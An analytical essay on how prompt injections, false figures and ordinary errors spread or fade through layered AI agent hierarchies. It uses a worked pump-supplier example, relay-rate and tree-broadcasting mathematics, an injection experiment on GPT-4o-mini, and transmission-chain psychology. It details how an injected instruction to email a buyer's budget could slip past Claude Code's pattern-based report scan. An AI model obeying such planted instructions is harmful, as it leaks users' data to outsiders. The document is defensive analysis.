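# Delegation depth and adversarial influence in hierarchical AI systems

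## How work and reports travel through layers of AI agents

In a hierarchical AI system, one AI agent receives a person's request, splits it up and hands the parts to other agents, which may split their parts and hand them on again. Results come back along the same route as written reports. An agent in the middle usually condenses the reports it gets before sending anything upward, so the person at the top reads a summary of summaries. An agent lower down may have read a web page that a stranger wrote to steer it, or may have misread a number. Whether the effect of the page or the mistake grows or shrinks on the way up depends partly on how many layers there are and what each layer passes along.

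An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads text and writes more, including requests such as "open this page" or "run this command". The surrounding software carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, until the model produces a final answer. The orchestrator is the agent at the top, which divides up the overall task and assembles the results. A subagent gets its task from another agent and reports back to it. The programmer Willison (2025), in *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”*, describes the usual pattern, in which a subagent starts with a fresh context, solves a single problem and returns the answer to its parent agent.

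### Why one agent hands work to another

Agents delegate work mainly because their context windows are limited. Everything a model works from has to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and quality tends to drop well before the window is full. Developers call this context rot. In *LCM*, a paper on how agents manage their memory, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) consider even windows of more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words) too small for jobs that run over several days. In its documentation for the coding agent Codex, OpenAI describes how test logs, error traces and command output pile up in the main conversation until they bury the requirements and decisions that matter. A subagent can do the work that produces this output in its own window and return only its findings.

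Subagents also save time because they run in parallel. According to *Subagents*, part of the documentation for the AI code editor Cursor, ten parallel searches on a faster model take about as long as one search by the main agent. Developers can also specialize a subagent by giving it narrow instructions, a cheaper model, or tools that let it read files but not change them. Cursor suggests using a separate subagent only to check finished work, since agents sometimes mark a task as done when the code does not run.

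Cursor estimates that five subagents working in parallel use roughly five times as many tokens as one agent. Each subagent also has to gather its own background before it can start. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for software developers, recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before.

### What goes down and what comes back

Each passage of content from one agent to the next, in either direction, is a hop. On the way down the most important item is the task message. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent does not see the conversation that led to its task. As Anthropic explains in the product's documentation, it starts with a description of its role, a task message that the parent agent composes, and in most cases the project's standing instruction files. If a user has told the main agent in conversation to stay out of some folder, and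 the parent leaves that out of the task message, the subagent has no way of knowing. (Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.)

Authority also passes down from agents to their subagents. Subagents in OpenAI's Codex inherit the main session's sandbox, the restrictions on which files and networks an agent can access. OpenAI says that subagents in its Agents API inherit the main agent's connections to outside services, along with the credentials for them. Claude Code lets a developer choose a permission mode for each subagent, but that choice has no effect when the main conversation runs in one of the modes that approve actions with few questions. Developers can still withhold particular tools from subagents. If they don't, an agent at the bottom of the tree that reads web pages written by strangers may hold much of the top agent's power.

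Subagents mostly report back in summaries, and each summary drops some detail. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, a subagent in this open-source agent program announces its result to its direct parent, which combines the results of all its children before reporting upward. Each level receives announcements only from its own children, so an orchestrator two layers above a subagent sees none of that subagent's own words unless the agent in between copies them. A fuller record often exists. Claude Code, for example, keeps every subagent's transcript on disk, for 30 days by default, but does not add it to the parent's context with the report.

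Agents can use shared files to exchange information without relaying it through the hierarchy. In the Agents API, the main agent and all its subagents share one file system, so any agent that can open files there can read a note that another has saved. Information passes between them in a single hop, however far apart they are in the hierarchy.

### Thirteen agents and one poisoned page

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an orchestrator which of nine pump makers a factory should buy from. The orchestrator assigns three makers to each of three team leads, and each lead assigns one maker to each of three readers. The readers open the makers' web pages and report to their leads. The leads report to the orchestrator, which writes a recommendation. Eight readers find ordinary pages, but the ninth finds a page that someone has poisoned, meaning written or altered to influence any AI agent that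 reads it.

Twelve links connect the thirteen agents here. If each link carries one task down and one report up, the whole job takes 24 hops. The poisoned page is not an agent, so its content enters the system at the ninth reader, the entry point, and can reach the orchestrator in two hops. If a lead or the orchestrator repeats the content in a follow-up task, it travels back down to agents that never saw the page.

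| Agents that the content could reach | Number | Hops from the poisoned reader |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own team lead | 1 | 1 |
| The orchestrator | 1 | 2 |
| The other readers in the same team | 2 | 2 |
| The other team leads | 2 | 3 |
| The readers in the other teams | 6 | 4 |

Delegation depth is the number of agent-to-agent hand-offs between the top agent and the agent that does a piece of work. The leads work at depth one and the readers at depth two. Turn depth is the number of steps that a single agent has taken. A reader that opens forty pages one at a time has a turn depth of at least forty but is still at delegation depth two. It may make mistakes because its context has filled up, which is a different problem from the distortion that occurs when several agents retell the same finding. The number of agents is a third quantity. An orchestrator that manages twelve readers directly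 runs as many agents as the purchasing system does, but its readers are at depth one. Claude Code has separate settings for the number of turns a subagent may take, the number of layers below the main conversation, and the number of subagents that may run at the same time.

The poisoned page might carry a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an agent reads in the hope that the agent will treat it as an instruction. This can work because a model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text in its context window, and has to infer which parts are instructions. Suppose the page includes an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI systems comparing suppliers to email the buyer's budget to a certain address. If an agent adopts that aim, the system has acquired an injected goal, meaning one that comes from an outsider rather than the purchasing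 manager.

The page could mislead a reader without containing any instructions. It might state that an independent laboratory measured a failure rate of 0.2 percent for the maker's pumps, when no laboratory did. Or it might list real test results but only the favorable ones, which biases the comparison and is harder to catch. A reader can also make a mistake without any attacker, such as taking a price in Canadian dollars for one in US dollars.

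These cases depend on the agents above in different ways. The instruction has an effect only if an agent obeys it and is able to carry it out. If the reader cannot send email, the instruction must reach an agent that can, and must still be recognizable as an instruction when it gets there. The false failure rate tilts the recommendation even when every agent does as its parent asked, because the reader's job is to pass on facts about pumps and it reports the figure as an ordinary finding. The currency mistake travels in the same way, but nobody chose whether it would help or hurt any of the nine makers. It could begin at any layer, including in the orchestrator's first task message.

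Anthropic already treats subagent reports as a possible route of attack. Claude Code scans each subagent's final report before the main agent reads it. The scan alters text that imitates the program's own system messages so that it reads as plain text, and it puts a marker line above reports that contain certain imitations or mention settings for bypassing permissions. A header adds that any instructions in the report are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. But Anthropic acknowledges that the scan matches patterns and does not judge intent. A polite sentence asking for the budget would probably go through unmarked, and so would the invented failure rate, since it doesn't resemble anything the scan searches for.

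### How deep products let the tree grow

Claude Code's limit on nesting subagents changed twice within six months. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) first let subagents start their own subagents, in chains of up to five levels. By late July, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), a new version had turned nesting off by default and introduced a cap of 20 subagents running at once. By the end of November the default allowed nesting again, to three layers. For Codex, the June version of OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default depth of one, which let the main agent delegate but not its subagents. By September OpenAI's list of subagent settings for Codex no longer included a depth limit, only a cap on simultaneous threads.

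| Product | Documentation | Default layers below the main agent | Default limit on simultaneous subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session |
| Cursor | Cursor, November 2026 | 2 | Not specified |
| OpenClaw | OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 (also the maximum) | 5 active children per agent |
| Codex | OpenAI, June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenAI Responses API (multi-agent beta) | OpenAI, July 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 across the whole tree |

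The purchasing system has a depth of two, so it would fit within the default nesting limits of Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. The team leads could not have appointed readers under Codex's June default.

A limit on depth does little to limit the number of agents. OpenClaw's cap of five active children applies to each agent separately, so a full tree of five layers could in theory hold 3,905 subagents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Claude Code allows three layers and normally lets at most twenty subagents run at once across the whole tree, but it doesn't limit the total over a session.

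These figures describe what the software permits rather than how people use it, and they exclude the much larger agent teams that AI laboratories run for their own work. The user also does not always choose the shape of the tree. At most settings ChatGPT delegates only when asked, but at the setting OpenAI calls Ultra it can start subagents unprompted. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to the company's most recent public model, includes advice for developers whose agents start more subagents than the task needs.

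The makers explain their limits mainly by cost and predictability. OpenAI cautioned Codex users that a higher depth limit could turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of delegation, each adding cost and delay. Anthropic introduced its five-level cap to prevent runaway trees. Ehrlich and Blackman point out that, at the extreme, an agent may hand its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, which does the same, and so on, without any agent ever doing the work.

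Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, has no depth limit. When one subagent wants to start another, it must declare which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it cannot name anything to keep, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that responsibility must therefore shrink at every level until some agent does the work, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But the rule relies on the subagent's own description of what it keeps. An agent can satisfy it by keeping a trivial part and passing on the rest, so the rule does not rule out long chains.

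### Anthropic's case for fewer subagents

Much of this depth may be unnecessary. In *Building agents* (Anthropic, October 22, 2026), Diane Sarkis advises companies to consider folding many of their subagents back into the main agent's loop. Anthropic's applied AI team compared designs across several enterprise deployments and found that a single agent with "skills" (packages of instructions that it loads only when a task calls for them) frequently gave better results than a hierarchy of subagents, and often cost less and answered faster. It also frequently beat a single agent with one enormous prompt. One company found that the dozen or so specialist subagents behind its customer service slowed replies and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

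Sarkis attributes part of the problem to how companies are organized. Each team in a large company builds an agent for its own product, so the finished system mirrors the organization chart. Other designs put a classifier, a fixed reasoning pipeline and several recommendation branches under an orchestrator, mostly to handle work that current models can do without that help. In such cases, Anthropic usually responds that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the need.

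The article still recommends subagents where a single agent's performance measurably degrades as its context fills, where tasks can run in parallel and nobody needs their contexts afterwards, and where one agent struggles to pick the right tool or has conflicting instructions. The purchasing system's nine readers arguably fit the second case. The three team leads are harder to justify. An orchestrator can probably handle nine short reports by itself, and without the leads the poisoned content would be one hop from the top instead of two.

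The comparisons behind this advice cover quality, cost and speed. A flatter design can also increase or reduce exposure to attack. Fewer agents retell each finding, so there are fewer chances for accidental errors. But if the company also merges the reader agents into the main loop, the poisoned page enters verbatim into the context of the agent that holds the budget file and the email account.

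## What it means for influence to grow or shrink with depth

Removing the three team leads from the purchasing system would bring the poisoned page one hop closer to the orchestrator. It would also leave three fewer agents for the page to influence. Whether the attack has become worse depends on which effect one counts, and people use the word "amplify" for at least four different things:

- the chance that content reaches a given layer at all
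- the number of agents it reaches
- its fidelity, meaning how closely what arrives matches what entered
- the harm that the agents holding it can do

Different measures of influence can move in opposite directions. If the orchestrator repeats the page's instruction in a new round of tasks, more agents may receive it, even though the chance that any particular agent does falls with each hop. Fidelity can also drop while harm rises. "The maker's page cites a laboratory figure of 0.2 percent" might become "failure rate: 0.2 percent", a less faithful copy that a buyer is more likely to act on. An instruction that arrives intact except for one wrong letter in the email address has high fidelity but is useless to the attacker.

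Harm also depends on what an agent is allowed to do and how often it does it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. The harm grows even though the content has reached only one agent and made no agent-to-agent hops.

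### Along a chain

The relay rate, r, is the probability that an agent that receives content passes it on in working form. For the emailed budget, "working form" means that the message still names the action and the address. If every hop has the same relay rate and the hops are independent, the content survives d hops with probability r^d. With r = 0.3, that probability is 30 percent after one hop, 9 percent after two, 2.7 percent after three and 0.8 percent after four.

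At this relay rate, content from the ninth reader in the purchasing system would reach the orchestrator 9 percent of the time, or 30 percent without the team leads.

### Down a tree

Now suppose the content starts at the top, perhaps because the orchestrator read the page itself, and every agent delegates to five others (a fan-out, b, of 5). Four layers down there are 5^4 = 625 agents. Each has a 0.81 percent chance of receiving the content, so we expect 625 × 0.0081, or about 5, to receive it. In general, the expected number at layer d is (br)^d, which here is 1.5^4. The expected number of agents reached therefore grows with each layer, even though the chance of reaching any one agent falls.

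An agent that holds the content passes it to br others on average, where b is the fan-out and r is the relay rate. If br is above 1, the expected number of agents holding the content grows with every layer, and if it is below 1, the number shrinks towards zero. The threshold is a relay rate of 20 percent for a fan-out of five and 5 percent for a fan-out of twenty, so a wide tree can spread content even when most of its agents drop it.

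The same threshold applies to honest findings on their way up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) proves that if each agent with b reports keeps each one with probability exactly 1/b, every tree delivers one finding to the top on average, whatever its shape or size.

### Up a tree

For content that enters at the bottom, let p(k) be the probability that an agent k layers above the leaves receives it from at least one of its children. A given child has the content with probability p(k−1) and relays it with probability r, so the content fails to arrive from that child with probability 1 − r·p(k−1). It fails to arrive from any of the b children with that probability raised to the power b. Hence

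p(k) = 1 − (1 − r·p(k−1))^b

where p(0) is the chance that a leaf starts out with the content. If only one leaf in the whole tree is poisoned, there is a single path to the top and the formula reduces to the chain rule. The table uses a fan-out of five throughout. In the last two columns each leaf has a 1 percent chance of having read a poisoned page.

| Layers below the top | Leaves | One poisoned leaf, r = 0.3 | All leaves poisoned, r = 0.3 | 1% of leaves poisoned, r = 0.3 | 1% of leaves poisoned, r = 0.15 |
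|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 25 | 9% | 76% | 2.2% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 125 | 2.7% | 73% | 3.3% | 0.42% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.8% | 71% | 4.8% | 0.31% |

An attacker who poisons one page out of 125 reaches the top of a three-layer tree 2.7 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent for an attacker who poisons all 125. Adding more layers barely lowers the second figure, which levels off near 68 percent. If r were 0.15, which puts br below 1, it would keep falling with depth, from 56 percent with one layer to 35 percent with two and 24 percent with three.

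The last two columns are probably closer to ordinary web research, where an attacker controls a small share of the pages. Each extra layer multiplies the number of leaves by five, so the agents in a deeper tree read more untrusted material. The top agent's exposure rises with depth at r = 0.3, because the extra poisoned pages outweigh the extra losses in relaying, but falls with depth at r = 0.15.

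The comparisons above hold the fan-out fixed. If the amount of reading is fixed instead, depth always helps against this kind of attack. With 1 percent of pages poisoned and r at 0.3, an orchestrator that supervises 125 readers directly receives the poisoned content 31 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent for a tree with three layers and a fan-out of five. Deeper trees can therefore be safer than shallow trees that read the same number of pages, yet more exposed when the added depth means they read more pages.

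He's argument for depth is of the first kind. Only the top agent's context lasts for the whole task, so an error that enters it stays, while a subagent's errors can vanish when the subagent finishes. With N findings, a flat design puts N items into the top context, and a tree of k tiers puts in only N^(1/k) summaries. For 125 findings and three tiers, the top context receives 5 items instead of 125. If each item has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, that context stays free of errors 90 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. But the formula uses the same chance of error for a summary as for a raw finding, even when the summary covers 25 findings, any of which could have been poisoned. It also counts any contamination as total failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh.

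Depth filters out useful content as readily as harmful content. In the three-layer tree, a true warning that only one reader has found has the same 2.7 percent chance of reaching the top. Depth helps only if agents relay harmful content less often than useful content, or if the system has enough copies of the useful content that it can lose some.

### What retelling cannot put back

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits every chain of reports. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Information here means mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A team lead who has only a reader's report cannot know more about the web page than the report contains, however capable the lead is.

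*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to teams of language models. It compares an agent that sees the full context with one that sees only messages based on that context. The first agent could write the same messages for itself and then decide as the second would, so its best achievable error rate is at least as low. In experiments on questions that require linking several facts, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every reasoning budget except the smallest.

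*PACE* (2026) points out that the bound on teams applies in practice only when the team and the single agent have the same budget of reasoning tokens and the single agent does not get worse as its context fills. Tran and Kiela also allow for the possibility that it does get worse. A model that uses a long context badly is in effect working from a damaged copy of it, and the inequality does not rule out that a good set of summaries could be more useful than that copy.

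The inequality provides little security because it limits only the total information that survives, and a harmful instruction needs very little. Choosing one of nine pump makers takes about 3.2 bits, and a twenty-character email address takes roughly a hundred. A summary can lose 99 percent of a page and still keep the attacker's one-sentence request for the budget. The inequality also applies only if the content has no other route to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator opens the page itself, or reads a file that the reader saved to shared storage, the chain no longer limits what the orchestrator can learn, including both the truth about the pumps and the attacker's exact words.

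### Recovering one bit from many leaves

A tree, unlike a chain, makes many copies of a message, and many unreliable copies can together be informative. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) shows how unreliable the copies can be while still being informative together. In its model, a root holds one random bit and sends it to b children, each of which sends the bit it received to b children of its own, and so on. Each hop flips the bit with probability e, independently of the others. Someone who knows e then guesses the root's bit from all the bits at a distant layer.

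If b(1 − 2e)^2 is greater than 1, the guess stays better than a coin toss by a margin that does not shrink to zero, however deep the tree. If it is less than 1, the margin shrinks to zero as the tree gets deeper. With b = 3, the margin persists when 1 − 2e > 0.577, which means an error rate below about 21 percent per hop.

An example shows where the square comes from. At e = 0.15 and ten layers, a single leaf matches the root only 51.4 percent of the time. But on average, about 1,670 more of the 59,049 leaves hold the right bit than the wrong one, whereas random bits would typically give a surplus of around 240. At e = 0.25 the expected surplus is only about 58, well below what chance alone would typically produce. Each layer multiplies the expected surplus by b(1 − 2e) and the random variation by the square root of b, so the surplus grows faster only if b(1 − 2e)^2 exceeds 1.

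This is a stricter condition than br > 1. In an equivalent description by Evans and colleagues, each hop copies the bit faithfully with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss. At e = 0.25 half the hops are faithful, so with b = 3 the number of untouched copies grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer. About 58 of the 59,049 leaves hold a bit that no hop disturbed, but nobody can tell which ones. This doesn't matter for an injected instruction, because an agent that receives it in working form can act on it without consulting anyone else. So the looser threshold seems relevant for instructions, and the stricter one for facts that somebody has to piece together from conflicting reports.

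How the leaves report also matters. Mossel's *Survey*, a review of results on information flow in trees, compares one large vote over all the leaves with a series of small votes, in which each agent takes the majority of its children and passes up only the winner. With three children per agent, the large vote works up to the full 21 percent error rate. The series of votes fails once e reaches one sixth, about 17 percent, even though no agent makes a mistake on the way up. Between the two rates, an orchestrator that could see every leaf would do better than chance, while one that received only the winners of the last round of votes would be guessing if the tree were deep enough.

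The bit can survive with far fewer agents per layer when agents hear from more than one parent. In a tree, the number of agents per layer has to grow exponentially with depth for the bit to survive. According to *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018), growth slightly faster than the logarithm of the depth is enough in some networks with several incoming links per node, provided the error rate is low.

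These theorems assume that every node passes on the same bit. That assumption fits an orchestrator giving all its subagents the same instruction, but not nine readers opening nine different pages. He points out that the branches of an agent tree usually do different parts of the work, so a wide fan-out provides no spare copies for correcting an error.

### Control loss in firms and in agent chains

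In economics, *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses the chain rule to explain why firms do not grow without limit. If each subordinate carries out the same fraction a of a superior's intentions, the workers at the bottom of a firm with n levels carry out a^(n−1) of what the top intended. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90 percent of instructions survive the first step and 95 percent of those survive the second, so 85.5 percent reach the worker.

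In Williamson's argument, each extra level in a firm means that facts are retold once more on their way up and instructions once more on their way down. The top executive's attention is also limited, so in a larger firm the executive gets less detail about each part. Williamson called the combined effect control loss, and held that it occurs even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing.

In the model, useful output is proportional to (as)^(n−1), where s is the number of subordinates per manager. This has the same form as (br)^d. If s is 5 and a is 0.9, each new level multiplies the workforce by 5 but useful output by only 4.5. The firm pays for the whole workforce, so eventually another level costs more than it brings in.

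Calvo and Wellisz objected that the limit depends on how supervision works, and disappears if employees cannot tell when someone is checking on them. Marris and Mueller objected that effective monitoring could reduce errors as a message moves along. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both objections, the second by arguing that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That argument holds if the monitor sees only the copy. But a manager who walks down to the shop floor, or an agent that reopens the source page, can compare the copy with the original and correct errors that earlier retellings introduced.

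Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same rule to AI agents. They present their model as conceptual and assume that each hop loses 3 percent of the user's intent, so a chain of five loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. They point out that intent can be lost even if an agent has no interests of its own, because the user may not have written the goal completely, the agent may read sources the user never sees, and the user sees results but not the steps that led to them.

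From 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, labelled for coordination failures, He estimates that about 6 percent of briefs from one agent to another go off target. At that rate, about 27 percent would go off target over five hops. The estimate rests almost entirely on one software framework in which the number of hand-offs varied enough to be informative. It is probably somewhat high, because runs that are already going wrong tend to have more hand-offs.

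Unless agents can tell an attacker's instructions from the user's, low control loss strengthens the attacker's control as well as the user's, a problem Williamson had no reason to consider. A chain that preserves 97 percent of the user's intent at each hop may preserve an attacker's instruction equally well, in which case the instruction would survive five hops 86 percent of the time.

### When relay rates vary

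Everything so far has assumed that r is the same at every hop and that hops are independent. Neither is quite true.

He measured how often an agent carries a search result forward, using 16,082 steps from real research sessions. A result counted as carried if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. The agent carried forward 57 percent of results that arrived alone, 50 percent of those that arrived in twos, 38 percent in threes and 31 percent in fives. The rate stayed near a third for larger batches of up to about 41 results, so batch size affects it only while batches are small. Crowding matters more over a whole session. The agent was less likely ever to use a source that arrived when its context already held many others. An orchestrator with 125 direct readers might therefore end up using a smaller share of their reports than one with five, even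 if it picked up about a third of each batch on arrival.

The figure for five results is close to the 0.3 in the examples above and gives br of about 1.5. But it comes from one agent carrying ordinary search results into its own next turn, and it counts results the agent had no use for as losses. Relay rates for injected instructions, which later sections report, vary far more. The rate may also change with the layer, since a subagent's whole report differs in kind from a single search result. He calls using one constant for all levels an idealization.

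Losses also follow patterns. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) follows tool results as the software around a model trims and forwards them, and finds that the loss at each boundary depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the structure of the data. For example, software that keeps only the first part of each report always passes on a sentence at the top and drops one at the bottom.

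The simple chain rule, which multiplies the average relay rate by itself for each hop, underestimates how many of an attacker's texts get through whenever some texts are consistently better at surviving than others. Suppose that 30 percent of the texts always survive a hop and the other 70 percent never do. The average relay rate is 0.3, so the rule predicts that 0.8 percent of the texts will arrive after four hops, but 30 percent do. In a milder case, half the texts have a relay rate of 0.1 and half a rate of 0.5. The average is still 0.3, but 3.1 percent arrive after four hops. An attacker can also test many wordings and keep the best.

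In a tree with many poisoned leaves, assuming that agents act independently can instead overstate influence. The 73 percent in the example depends on five sibling agents deciding separately. If they run the same model and read the same text, they may all relay it or all drop it. If siblings always act alike but layers remain independent, the figure falls from 73 percent to 2.7 percent.

The simple rule can still work reasonably well for ordinary mistakes. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) assume that the steps of a task fail independently, so that success rates multiply. They call this a simplification and acknowledge evidence that errors already in an agent's context make further errors more likely. They tested the assumption on reconciling a ledger, with a fresh agent taking over every five entries. They used separate measurements of how a single agent's performance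 declines and how much each hand-off loses to predict success rates at 20, 50 and 100 entries. Each prediction was within 9 percentage points of the actual rate. The test covered only one task and one AI model, and it did not include an attacker.

### Turn depth in a single agent

One experiment appears to show directly that depth weakens an attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, twenty office tasks such as checking a calendar or summarizing a report. Each task had a planned sequence of three tools. In each trial, one tool's output contained an injected instruction, such as to forward the data to an outside address. The attack succeeded in 60 percent of trials when the instruction was in the first tool's output, 20 percent when it was in the second's, and 10 percent when it was in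 the third's. It never succeeded at positions four and five.

Rashidi separates the chance that the agent meets the injection from the chance that it obeys once it has met it.

| Position of the injection | Met it | Obeyed, of those that met it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second tool | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third tool | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |

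Most of the fall between the first and second positions comes from the first factor. The agent often had its answer after one tool and stopped, so it never saw the poisoned output. The zeros at positions four and five come mainly from the experiment's design, because no task needed a fourth tool.

The decline in obedience is more interesting but much less certain. Rashidi suggests that an agent that has already read two harmless results has a firmer sense of its task and is more likely to ignore an instruction that does not fit. The study cannot rule out other explanations, such as a difference in kind between tasks that reach a third tool and those that end sooner. Each of the later positions had only seven encounters, so the pattern would disappear if two or three trials had the opposite outcome.

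Even the overall rates are imprecise with 20 trials per condition. The 95 percent confidence interval is 39 to 78 percent for the first position, 8 to 42 for the second, and 3 to 30 for the third. Only the drop from the first position to the second is statistically significant. The second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never carried out an attack at any position, partly because it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials at the first position.

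An attacker can also inject at several positions at once. The attack succeeded at at least one position in fifteen of the twenty tasks, so Rashidi estimates that injections in every tool's output could succeed in up to 75 percent of tasks. As with the 125 poisoned leaves, the protection that depth gives against one poisoned source is weak evidence that it protects against many.

None of this measures delegation depth. A single agent read the attacker's exact words when it encountered them, and no other agent had summarized them first, so the relay rate did not affect the results. The two effects that Rashidi found also may not carry over to a hierarchy. An agent that stops early avoids the pages it has not yet opened, but an orchestrator that sends nine readers to nine pages ensures that every page is opened. And if a run of harmless results makes an agent harder to distract, a subagent with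 a fresh context starts without that protection.

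## What repeated retelling does to a message

A relay rate treats each message as either surviving a hop in working form or being lost, but a message can also arrive with its content changed. Random changes would mostly blur the message. If the changes tend in one direction, however, the orchestrator will receive much the same kind of report regardless of what the agents at the bottom have read.

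Psychologists study these changes with transmission chains. One person reads or hears some material and later recalls it. The next person gets only that recollection, recalls it in turn, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Researchers usually run several chains from the same starting material to distinguish changes that recur across chains from accidents in a single chain.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method, known as serial reproduction, in 1932. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews what he and later researchers found. Bartlett's material became much shorter, until only the gist remained. Participants also changed it to fit what they already knew. Supernatural events in Native American folk tales made no sense to English participants, who dropped them or replaced them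 with more familiar events. Even so, folk tales survived better than Bartlett's other material. Bartlett attributed this to people already knowing how a folk tale goes.

In later experiments, stories moved towards gender stereotypes, and descriptions of everyday events became more abstract with each retelling. But the most familiar material does not always survive best. In a 2001 experiment by Barrett and Nyhof, descriptions that broke a few ordinary expectations survived better than either entirely ordinary or bizarre ones.

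Researchers disagree about whether people who retell a message copy it with random errors or rebuild it from cues about what matters. Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* that ordinary chain experiments often cannot separate the two processes, because the two accounts make overlapping predictions. But a consistent drift in one direction, like the one Bartlett saw, is easier to explain if people rebuild the message.

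### Lost detail and lasting alarm

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used the method to study warnings about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in these conversations and tracked each down the chains.

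In a typical chain, the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next position, and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at each step, which corresponds to a relay rate of about 0.8. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53 percent of the pieces in one chain's first message were missing from another's, and this rose to 87 percent by the tenth position.

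The researchers separately classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Positive and negative sentences both became rarer as the conversations got shorter, but the positive ones declined faster. People late in a chain therefore heard fewer warnings than people early in it, but they also heard even less positive information to weigh against those warnings.

Two effects seem to lie behind this. Speakers who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on relatively more of the negative content, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' opinions then moved about 45 percent of the way towards the tone of what they heard. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains with both effects, a balanced message passed among worried people soon came to reflect their view. After 50 retellings most messages were strongly positive or negative, and even a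 balanced message among neutral people could drift to either extreme. These larger swings come from the simulation. In the experiment, participants differed too much from one another for the researchers to study the amplification closely.

### Attractors and the shared prior

An attractor is a form of content that different starting texts move towards as they are retold. The idea comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argued that people reshape what they learn from others towards forms their minds already favor. In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish gave a mathematical account of where a chain of retellings ends up.

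Their account assumes that listeners are Bayesian. Such a listener starts with a prior, a probability for each possible message, and adjusts it to fit the evidence. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, give the example of someone who says "I bought a pear at the farmers' market" in a noisy room. Suppose the sound fits "bear" perfectly (a likelihood of 1) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8). The listener's prior is 0.1 for "bear" and 0.9 for "pear", since few people buy bears. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear". The posterior, or probability after hearing the sound, is therefore 0.72/(0.1 + 0.72) for "pear", or 88 percent.

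Now suppose the listener picks a word at random according to the posterior, choosing "pear" 88 percent of the time, and says it to the next listener, who does the same. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if everyone shares the same prior, the messages in such a chain eventually follow that prior, whatever the first message was. Far enough down the chain, listeners would choose "pear" 90 percent of the time even if the first speaker had bought a bear.

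The proof is short. Let h be what a speaker means and d what the listener hears, and suppose that speakers' meanings already follow the prior p(h). The listener hears d with overall probability p(d) and then draws a new meaning h′ from the posterior p(h′|d). Adding up over everything the listener might hear gives

Σ p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′)

which is the prior again. So once a chain follows the prior it continues to do so. A standard result about random processes covers the rest: as long as every meaning has some chance of turning into every other, a chain that starts anywhere else moves towards the same distribution.

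An example with only two versions shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a subagent in the purchasing system can report a figure flatly, as "failure rate: 0.2 percent" (version A), or with its source, as "the maker claims a failure rate of 0.2 percent" (version B). An agent that receives A keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise adds a source. An agent that receives B drops the source with probability 0.3, turning B into A. If x is the chance that one agent holds A, the chance for the next agent is 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x). These chances are equal only when x = 0.75, and each hop removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.75.

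| Hops | Chance of A, starting from A | Chance of A, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% |

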